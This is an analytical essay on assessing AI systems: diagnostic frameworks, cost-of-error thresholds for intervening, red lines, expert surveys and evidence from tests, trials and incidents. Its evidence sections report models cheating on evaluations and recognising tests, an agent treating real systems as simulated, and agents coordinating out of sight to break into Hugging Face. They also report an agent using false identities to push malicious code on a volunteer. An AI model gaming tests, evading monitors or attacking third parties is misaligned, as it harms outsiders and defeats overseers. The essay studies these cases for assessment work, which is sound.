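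Because so few AI failures are on record, wide bands suit AI better than precise probabilities, but they can be too wide to settle a decision. Suppose the server agent has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of deleting an important database in the next year, and that this would cost between $1 million and $10 million (these numbers are invented). The expected loss is then between $1,000 (0.001 × $1 million) and $100,000 (0.01 × $10 million). If the company accepts expected losses up to $20,000, two assessors who agree on both bands can still disagree about whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

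The search for scenarios may therefore be more useful than the totals. Wisakanto and colleagues criticize current methods for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions about which risks matter. Before the server agent had deleted any logs, an assessor who has to go through everything it can do would ask what might happen if it did.

### Interviews and a maturity matrix

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for outside assessors who examine both what a system does and how people built and run it. A test of the server agent would not reveal that the staff who were supposed to read its logs had stopped months earlier, but interviews might. The paper calls its approach "assurance" instead of auditing because the aim is to improve systems, not just find violations.

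The framework has four parts. The responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life. The interview protocol has questions for each group, from the organization's leaders to the people the system affects. The maturity matrix is a rubric for comparing each stage with best practice. The report template ends with recommendations for improvement.

Kim and colleagues made it a design requirement that there be evidence their framework is usable and effective, and they have begun to collect that evidence. They applied the framework to a tool that labels business documents in a large company and to one that allocates housing assistance in a public agency. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They conclude that the framework can reveal problems specific to a system, but say it needs larger and longer studies.

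The evidence is a reasonable start, but it does little to establish reliability. The research team ran both pilots itself, and the experts gave opinions on the framework without using it to assess a system. The argument for the framework's validity also has a gap, because Kim and colleagues treat it as widely accepted that better processes cause better outcomes and do not try to show it. The premise is plausible, but a company could have excellent procedures and still run an agent that evades them.

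### M-CARE and its case reports

Two other frameworks start from something a model has already done. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) adapts the clinical case report, the standard format doctors use to describe an individual patient. Its opening example is OpenAI's withdrawal in April 2025 of a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users and agree with false statements. People described the problem as sycophancy, an alignment failure or over-optimization, and had no standard way to compare it with problems in other models.

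M-CARE belongs to a research program that Jeong calls Model Medicine. He explains a model's behavior as the product of its "core" (weights and training) and its "shell" (instructions and surroundings). An M-CARE report has 13 sections. The first six identify the model and its instructions, state the concern, summarize what happened, explain how the evidence was obtained, give the model's history and present the findings. The other seven cover the diagnosis, alternative explanations, an assessment on four axes, possible treatments, the model's own account, the likely course of the problem and a plan for follow-up.

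The four axes are the core's default behavior, the influence of the instructions, whether the two support or oppose each other, and the context. They matter because the right intervention depends on the cause of the behavior. In Jeong's best-supported case, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate or betray the other. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds without special instructions, but in only about 20% when one copy was told to win aggressively and the other never to lose. The instructions had caused the change, so removing them would reverse it without retraining.

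The same comparison could help with the server agent. If it uses other teams' passwords only when its instructions tell it to finish every job, the company should probably rewrite the instructions before it considers retraining the model.

Jeong also grades the evidence for each case. Level 1 is an anecdote or a model's report about itself, level 2 is structured observation with partial controls, level 3 is a controlled experiment, and level 4 is an experiment that another research group has replicated. Of his 20 cases, 8 are at level 1, 11 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and none at level 4. The eight at level 1 all come from one agent's reports about itself. He acknowledges that a single research group documented all 20 cases and that four of the conditions he named might be aspects of a single problem.

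An assessment tool could use such grades to stop a well-written anecdote from counting as much as an experiment. But assigning a grade also takes judgment. Jeong puts the GPT-4o case at level 2 based on OpenAI's public statements, which another assessor might reasonably call level 1. He reports no test of whether different people would assign the same grade or reach the same diagnosis.

### Psychopathia Machinalis and its 32 dysfunctions

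*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) follows the model of psychiatric manuals. It groups 32 dysfunctions under seven axes: epistemic, cognitive, alignment, ontological, tool and interface, memetic, and revaluation. The dysfunctions range from making up facts ("Synthetic Confabulation") to discarding human constraints as obsolete ("Übermenschal Ascendancy"), and include sandbagging ("Covert Capability Concealment"). Each has diagnostic criteria, presumed causes and possible remedies.

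Unusually for this field, its developers tested whether people could apply the categories consistently. Twelve colleagues read 20 short incident descriptions and chose one of three diagnoses for each. On average, they chose the most common answer 83.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa for one pair of self-described experts was 0.70, well above that of Modgil's annotators when they decided when to interrupt an agent.

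The test was easier than these figures suggest. The participants' own votes determined the most popular answer, so even if all twelve had guessed at random, they would have matched it about 48% of the time, not 33%. Some descriptions also came close to giving the answer away. One said researchers had concluded that a model "lies about its own reasoning", and one of the three choices was explained as "Lies about its own reasoning process", so agreement on that item mainly shows that participants could match the words. Three of the twelve called themselves experts, which makes three possible pairs, but the kappa covers only one.

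### Whether psychiatric categories mislead

One objection to both frameworks is that their psychiatric terms carry assumptions that may be false of software. "Delusion" suggests a mind that holds a belief, and "syndrome" suggests a lasting condition inside the patient.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* describes its approach as "unequivocally analogical, not literal" and does not claim that AI systems are conscious or suffer. It justifies the analogy by arguing that psychiatry specializes in persistent patterns of behavior that emerge from a complex system. Jeong likewise says he means only a structural resemblance. He groups conditions by mechanism instead of symptom because two models that behave alike may need different remedies.

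These replies address the worry about minds, but not the worry about causes. One of the 20 incidents in the *Psychopathia Machinalis* pilot was a caching error that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Participants could diagnose it as leaking data between sessions, lying about reasoning or hiding abilities. They could not answer that it was a simple bug, even though the framework's own definition of a pathology excludes simple bugs. An engineer would repair the cache, not the model, so all twelve participants could have agreed on a diagnosis and still pointed the engineer toward the wrong part of the system.

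Diagnosing the server agent with "concealment" would imply that it deleted the log to hide its failure, when it may only have been freeing disk space. The description "deleted the log of a failed job" doesn't imply a motive. M-CARE partly guards against this problem by separating the original concern from the diagnosis and requiring the writer to consider other explanations. A tool for AI could adopt both practices without the medical vocabulary.

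### How the instruments compare

The table compares the six main instruments. "None found" means the searches for this comparison found no published test of whether different assessors agree. The only agreement data cover whether assessors give a problem the same label, not whether they agree that it justifies intervening.

| Instrument | Defined items | Rating anchors | Evidence grading | Summary judgment | Link to an intervention | Reliability data |
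|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian threshold assessment | Eight risks | Yes, for five levels of consequence | No, but officers record their evidence | No, the highest rating decides | Full assessment, changed scope or function, or no go-ahead | None found; user survey only |
| Council on Criminal Justice framework | Questions on prohibited uses, complexity and risk; four benefit factors | Brief descriptions of "low" and "substantial" | Only as one factor in the benefit rating | Partly, when the benefit factors conflict | Four recommended actions; immediate stop if prohibited | None found |
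| Probabilistic risk assessment workbook | List of system aspects | Bands with reference examples | Evidence and assumptions recorded | No, the workbook combines the estimates | Informs a separate decision | None found |
| AI assurance framework | Interview questions and maturity matrix | Descriptions of best practice | None found | Assurance report | Recommendations for improvement | None found; two pilots and six expert interviews |
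| M-CARE | 13 sections and four axes | Only for the evidence levels | Yes, four levels | Diagnosis | Possible treatments | None found |
| Psychopathia Machinalis | 32 dysfunctions | Diagnostic criteria, but no rating scale | No | Choice of diagnosis | Possible remedies | One pilot with 12 participants |

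## Where to set the threshold

Even if everyone assessing the server agent agreed on what it had done and on the chance that it would delete an important database in the next year, they would still have to decide whether that chance was high enough to justify restricting the agent. A test can't settle this, because the answer depends on what people would lose if the company restricted a harmless agent, what they would lose if it left a dangerous one alone, and how much each loss matters.

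Doctors have the same problem when deciding whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes a threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and the decision whether to act.

### The cost-of-error rule

An assessor can make two kinds of mistake. She can intervene when the system would have done no harm, with a loss F, or fail to intervene when it was going to cause harm, with a loss M. Each loss is how much worse the outcome is than if she had decided correctly.

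Let p be the probability that the system will cause harm unless someone intervenes. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − p) × F, because intervening is a mistake only if no harm was coming. The expected cost of not intervening is p × M. So intervening is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to medicine in 1975. In *The threshold model revisited* (2018), Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues write the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same rule, with B in place of M and H in place of F.

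Suppose that needlessly cutting off the agent's access to other teams' passwords would cost $10,000 in delays, and wrongly leaving it in place would cost $500,000 (both figures are invented). A miss then costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold is 10,000 / (10,000 + 500,000), or about 2%.

One assessor puts the probability of harm at 1%. By her estimate, leaving the agent alone has an expected cost of 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000, and restricting it has an expected cost of 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900, so she leaves it alone. A colleague puts the probability at 4%. His expected costs are $20,000 for leaving it alone and $9,600 for restricting it, so he restricts it. Better evidence might bring their probability estimates closer together.

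Suppose two assessors agree on 2%, but one thinks a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks 100 times. Their thresholds are 1/21, or 4.8%, and 1/101, or 1%, so the first assessor leaves the agent alone and the second restricts it. More tests of the agent would not help, because the assessors already agree about it. Part of their dispute may be factual, since an accountant could estimate the cost of rebuilding a database. The rest is about values, such as how much a customer's lost records matter compared with a week's delay for the staff.

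People seem to follow the rule only roughly. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukemia. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms, as the rule predicts. But a model that also included intuition and anticipated regret matched their choices better than the rule alone, even though the instructions stated the probability above which treatment was justified. An engineer who expects more blame for an outage than for a rare disaster may likewise apply a higher threshold than she would defend in writing.

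### Where the rule runs into trouble

Estimating p is difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found problems with every source of data. Tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing how likely anyone is to use it harmfully. Incident records are incomplete and often vague about what the AI system contributed. Experts can fill some gaps, but they need test results and incident records to calibrate their judgment.

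Assessors can apply the rule without a precise estimate, however, because they only need to judge whether p is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, they would reach the same decision anywhere in a plausible range of 5% to 40%. If the plausible range is 0.1% to 10%, the rule can't settle the decision, but the assessors at least know this is because the range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

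Assessors can also make the less obvious mistake of counting the same uncertainty twice, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn about in medicine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the server agent tends to hide its failures, and an agent with that tendency has a 10% chance of causing the $500,000 loss. An assessor can compare the 2% chance of the loss with the 2% threshold, or the 20% chance of the tendency with a threshold based on the tendency's average cost of $50,000, which is 10,000 / 60,000, or 17%. Both comparisons narrowly favor restricting the agent. But comparing the 2% with the 17% counts the 10% twice and makes the agent look far safer than it is.

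The two costs also tend to fall on different people. If the company would bear only $50,000 of the $500,000 loss and its customers the rest, a manager who considered only the company's interests would use the 17% threshold instead of the 2% threshold. Even if she assessed the evidence honestly, she would tolerate more than eight times as much risk as the customers would want.

F is easy to underestimate too, because it includes benefits that nobody sees. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that restricting what a model can do may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. They think such restrictions are warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to intervene. Cutting off the agent's access to other teams' passwords is targeted, but withdrawing the whole agent is not.

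### A ladder of thresholds

Interventions differ greatly in their downsides, so a single threshold for all of them makes little sense. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

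The same reasoning gives each step on the ladder of interventions its own threshold. If a step costs the same whether or not it turns out to be needed, F + M is simply the loss that the step prevents. The threshold for going one step further is then the extra cost divided by the extra loss prevented. Here is an invented ladder for the server agent, with a possible loss of $500,000:

| Step | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented | Worth taking above |
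|---|---|---|---|
| Keep fuller logs and review them weekly | $1,000 | $200,000 | 0.5% |
| Cut off other teams' passwords | $9,000 | $250,000 | 3.6% |
| Withdraw the agent | $40,000 | $50,000 | 80% |

The assessors who estimated 1% and 4% would now be only one step apart. Both would ask for fuller logs, and the one who estimated 4% would also cut off the passwords. The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the possible loss. If each step prevented a hundred times as much loss at the same cost, the company should withdraw the agent at a probability of 0.8%.

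A company needs less evidence to take a step it can undo. If it revokes an AI agent's password, for example, it can restore the password if new evidence clears the agent. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't be undone because nobody can recall the copies. A developer should therefore require much stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights than before offering the model on its own servers.

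A ladder of responses gives assessors more boundaries to disagree about, although each disagreement matters less, and makes it tempting to choose the mildest step every time.

### Why add a safety margin

A company may want to act before a system reaches the threshold. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), a memo based on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes safety buffers for this purpose. The buffer should be smaller when measurements are more precise and larger for more dangerous systems.

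In its tests, the server agent exceeded its permissions in 3 tasks out of 200, or 1.5%. Suppose the company will not tolerate a rate above 4%. With so few tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 4.3%, so the true rate could exceed that limit. If the agent had exceeded its permissions in 30 tasks out of 2,000, the interval would be 1.0% to 2.1%, and the company could use a much smaller margin below the 4% limit. Margins also allow for tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and for models that improve between tests. Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds for this purpose.

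But a margin can also add caution that is already included. The 2% threshold in the earlier example is low because a miss would be so harmful. If an assessor's estimate of p already allows for her uncertainty, lowering the threshold to 1% "to be safe" amounts to treating a miss as twice as harmful without saying so. Margins make sense for test scores and other imperfect measurements, but much less sense for a probability that already accounts for the imperfections.

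### Thresholds in numbers or in words

Caputo and colleagues want to sort AI systems into tiers by the likelihood and severity of the harm they might cause, and decide in advance what each tier requires. In their illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable.

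With numerical tiers, the public would know how much risk it is being asked to accept. Developers could compare safeguards by how much risk each removes for its price, and regulators could estimate the total risk from all companies. Cybersecurity looks like the best place to start. Organizations already report many attacks, and AI systems will probably break into poorly defended systems before well-defended ones, so small harms should give some warning of large ones.

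The numbers are least reliable where the possible losses are greatest. Caputo and colleagues accept that it is hard to estimate how severe a loss of control over an AI system would be. They would define tiers by scenarios where numbers don't work, and by capabilities where scenarios don't work either.

Developers are far from having numerical tiers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. California's SB 53 also quantifies severity but not likelihood. Jackson and colleagues summarize its definition of a catastrophic risk as one that could "plausibly contribute" to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

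Most developers use capability thresholds described in words. The main reason, given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), is that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Jackson and colleagues, like Touzet and colleagues, object that a capability is not itself a measure of risk. They add that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

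Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, think that capability thresholds can work if they have three properties:

- They are reasonably convenient to measure.
- They correspond closely to the threat, so that there is a good reason to think that a model with this level of ability makes the harm more likely.
- They are reasonably easy to resolve, meaning that experts who look at the results should agree on whether the model has passed the threshold.

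The third is a demand for inter-rater reliability, which Gekker and colleagues at Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models, call crucial. They want people to argue about a threshold while designing the test, not after seeing the results. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends thresholds specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion.

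The second and third properties are hard to satisfy together. Everyone can agree on whether a model scored above 80% on a quiz about computer security, but the score is a poor measure of the danger. The ability to replace a rare weapons expert is closely tied to the danger, but experts could argue for months about whether a model has it.

To illustrate their approach, Gekker and colleagues imagine an official worried about software developers who attack the power plants or waterworks that employ them. They suggest setting the threshold at the ability to write malicious code that spreads through the plant's network and, "with high probability", escapes standard security software. This is much more concrete than most AI developers' thresholds, but someone still has to decide how high that probability must be. The three properties are sensible requirements, but Gekker and colleagues leave testing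 them to future work.

As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers use a risk threshold to help choose the capability threshold, then test only for the capability. Testing stays simple, and if a developer publishes its reasoning, outsiders can see how it weighed false alarms against misses. A developer that only writes "significantly help" into its policy has also made this value judgment, but outsiders cannot see what it was.

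### Red lines and early action

Supporters of red lines want to prohibit some capabilities however good the safeguards are. The idea comes partly from the treaties banning chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed on five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out damaging cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their designers or regulators about any of these.

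The cost-of-error rule partly supports this position. As M grows, F / (F + M) approaches zero, so almost any real chance of a sufficiently terrible harm is too much. Estimating the exact chance then adds little, and mainly gives a developer under commercial pressure an estimate to dispute.

Red lines still need interpretation, though. The five use words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", which leave assessors as much to settle as the developers' own policies do. Red lines also ignore safeguards and benefits by design. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra Critical but released it with safeguards, and the model is close to the red line on cyberattacks, if not over it. A strict red line would have prevented the release and the risk that someone gets around the safeguards, but it would also have prevented Astra from helping people who repair software.

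Another reason to set a low threshold is that waiting for better evidence can do serious harm. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They argue that when harm spreads from one system to others, the damage from delay multiplies, while the downsides of acting early often only add up.

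Suppose a flaw in a widely used agent does $10,000 of damage in the first week, and the weekly damage doubles as the problem spreads. Restricting the agent costs $10,000 a week. Over six weeks, restricting it would cost $60,000, while leaving it unrestricted would cause $630,000 in damage. Kolt and colleagues would let regulators act on interim test results in cases where damage grows this quickly, much as OpenAI did when it tightened its controls on Astra early.

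Critics of precaution say that it gives up the gains from new technology without weighing them against the risk. The pandemic comparison answers this objection only for harms that spread as a pandemic does, and someone has to judge whether they will, usually from the same thin evidence. Kolt and colleagues suggest asking how closely an AI system is connected to other systems, which is at least easier to check than the probability of a disaster. False alarms also do lasting damage. Gekker and colleagues warn that if evaluations are too strict, people may have stopped trusting them by the time a real danger appears.

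### The Oxford survey

Experts broadly agree on what thresholds should be like, but much less on what should happen when a system crosses one. The best evidence is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025. Invitations went to 379 people, mostly from the expert network of the OECD, an organization of mainly wealthy countries, and 166 took part. Participants came in similar numbers from academia, government, business and civil society, and nearly half were from the United States or Britain.

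The survey contained 98 statements, which participants rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were:

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below thresholds | 1.44 |
| Capability thresholds should indicate when more safeguards are needed | 1.21 |
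| Red lines should help decide when to shut down a deployed system | 1.07 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development | 0.50 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should strictly determine the decision | 0.00 |

Participants disagreed most about thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold to identify the models that need closer attention. Compute is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of danger, and participants agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. They disagreed almost as much about using capability thresholds to decide on a pause.

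They supported sorting risks into three levels (0.90). A risk above an upper threshold would be unacceptable, and one below a lower threshold would need no further action. For risks in between, companies would have to add safeguards unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

The result of zero for strict decision rules matters most for a structured assessment tool. The main reason for it was that current risk estimates are unreliable. But participants agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), so they seem to want thresholds to prompt a judgment rather than replace it.

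The survey shows what experts preferred in autumn 2024, not what works. Thresholds that outsiders can verify are hard to oppose, so the high ratings for such qualities are not very informative. The questions also assumed that there should be thresholds. The number of respondents fell from about 160 at the start to about 113 at the end.

### Who should choose

Participants firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected thresholds set by governments alone (−0.42). They preferred thresholds set by panels that include companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

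Even an honest company that would bear only part of the harm has a reason to choose a higher threshold than the public would. Caputo and colleagues add that the pressure to cut corners is greatest for the most advanced systems, which are also the riskiest. They accept that companies know the technology best, but think the public and governments should decide how much risk is acceptable. Panels also have weaknesses. Some participants in the survey doubted that members of the public know enough to contribute much, and companies can gain undue influence over the officials and auditors who are supposed to check them.

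Who should set the threshold for the server agent depends on whom it could harm. If the worst it can do is delete its owner's files, the owner's managers can reasonably set the threshold. If it can reach customers' data, the customers should have a say, through a contract or a regulator. In either case, someone other than the assessor should set the threshold before she sees the results. Otherwise, an assessor who wants to keep the agent running can raise the threshold instead of disputing the evidence.

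## What evidence an assessment can rest on

An assessor can use the cost-of-error rule to turn a probability of harm into a decision, but she first has to estimate that probability from evidence. For the server agent, she has 200 test tasks, two incident reports and perhaps the agent's own explanation of why it deleted the log. For a new model, she might also have trials with human volunteers, attempts to break the safeguards, or studies of the model's inner workings. Nearly all of this evidence can support a finding of danger more strongly than a finding of safety.

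### What a system can do

In a capability test, a model attempts tasks and testers count how many it completes. A genuine success, such as breaking into a well-defended test network, is strong evidence that the model has the capability. A failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, and even the total depends on choices the analyst makes after the test.

METR (2026) ran into this in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol. METR expresses ability as a "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Its suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). Sol often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case it got hold of hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating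 than it had with any other public model tested on the same agent software, and calculated the result in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

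The first and last figures differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same runs. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the first is roughly the same as the figure for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

No way of handling cheated attempts is neutral. Counting one as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task properly, while counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Excluding cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies more on the developer than a successful measurement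 would have.

Analysts make a similar choice when they turn scores into levels. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, from the testing company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), suggests picking a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which a model's results drop to that rate. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy tasks, 40% of medium ones and 12% of hard ones. With a 10% cutoff it operates at the "hard" level, and with a 50% cutoff it doesn't reach "medium". A 12% success rate is enough for a burglar who can try many times, but far too low for a surgeon. An assessor who reads only the level can't tell which kind of situation the analyst had in mind.

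Tests also favor work that software can grade. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models do much worse on messy real research than their time horizons suggest. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff had models design new evaluations, none of which they found useful. In the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

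### Tests that fail to draw an ability out

A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could. Elicitation is the testers' term for the effort to get that best performance. When elicitation is weak, because of poor instructions, missing tools or too little time, the score reflects the quality of the testing as much as the model's ability.

Safety filters can have the same effect. In November the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that SemiAnalysis thinks filters held both models back. Astra came first when the three fields with active filters were excluded. An assessor who took the original scores as a measure of ability would have mistaken refusal for inability, and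 someone who got around the filters would have a more capable model than the assessor expected.

People can also fail to draw out what a model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on biology problems at a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping.

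Weak elicitation makes it harder to conclude from a failed dangerous-capability test that a model lacks the ability. It doesn't cast doubt on a pass, because a model that succeeds despite clumsy instructions has the ability, and better testers would only find more of it.

### What a system tends to do

The server agent can delete logs, but the company needs to know whether it will. To find out, testers place a system in situations where it could misbehave and count how often it does. OpenAI did this when it planted tempting targets around Astra's hacking tasks.

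These counts vary enormously with the setting. Astra never went after the planted targets in OpenAI's tests, but Tamindir reports that the models in GDPx's cybersecurity trials broke at least one task rule in 196 of 200 attempts. METR also believes that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats. A rate of misbehavior therefore describes a model in a particular situation, and the assessor has to judge how closely that situation resembles the one she is deciding about.

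A more serious problem than weak elicitation is that a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. METR observed Sol reasoning about its test environment. A new elicitation approach can succeed where earlier ones failed, but running more tests doesn't solve the recognition problem, because a model that recognizes one staged situation will probably recognize the others too.

Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows. The instructions for some hacking exercises said that everything was simulated and that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet accessible. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was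 that the systems gave the year as 2026. A bad result is therefore ambiguous as well, since a model may do things in what it believes is a simulation that it would not knowingly do in reality. This offers limited reassurance when the model can't reliably tell the two apart.

METR was somewhat reassured by Sol's open misconduct because OpenAI had caught and reported it. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but if good and bad behavior can each be reassuring or alarming, a test of behavior can't settle which response is right. METR responds that checking whether a model has learned to evade monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

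### Trials with people

The risk of misuse depends on how much a model adds to what a person could do without it, which researchers call uplift. The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare their results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did in the group with models and 5 of 76 (6.6%) did in the group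 without.

This null result is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

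Other measurements pointed to a modest benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing how few people had finished, the team devised an analysis that pooled the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want researchers to stop reporting "no significant difference" in such cases and use an equivalence test instead. In this test, researchers state beforehand the smallest effect that would worry them, then check whether the data exclude it. Their example is a fivefold improvement. The trial is reassuring by that standard, since both of its ranges end well below five, but it is inconclusive if a doubling would be worrying.

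The study's findings apply to the models of mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the end. Much of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model could remove that obstacle. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology tools had already reduced such errors and that people will get better at using models, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Some of the findings may hold for longer. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching, and a model that only writes better text won't change that.

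The choice of task matters as much as the date. In Zhang's computer-based study, novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. An assessor would be alarmed after seeing only that study, but fairly calm after seeing only the laboratory trial. The laboratory trial tests something closer to the danger, though Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory.

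Because trials take months and new models appear constantly, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how uplift rises with ordinary test scores, then estimating each new model's uplift from its scores. These estimates would help decide which models need a new trial. Using them in place of a trial would depend on the link between test scores and real performance, which the laboratory trial found to be weak.

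### What incidents add

In July and August 2026, three organizations disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorized action against real people or companies.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organizations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in its tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, which he refused to do.

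Incidents show what can happen, including things nobody had thought to test for, and how the people in charge respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided not to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. This decision about an intervention threshold went wrong, but hindsight makes it look easier than it was. Judging the staff fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts they had rightly dismissed.

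The same gap makes it hard to get a rate from incidents. A count says nothing about frequency without the number of runs in which the incident could have happened. Anthropic and AISI, unusually, published theirs:

| Organization | Runs with an incident | Runs reviewed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI | 10 | 122 | 8.2%, or 1 in 12 |

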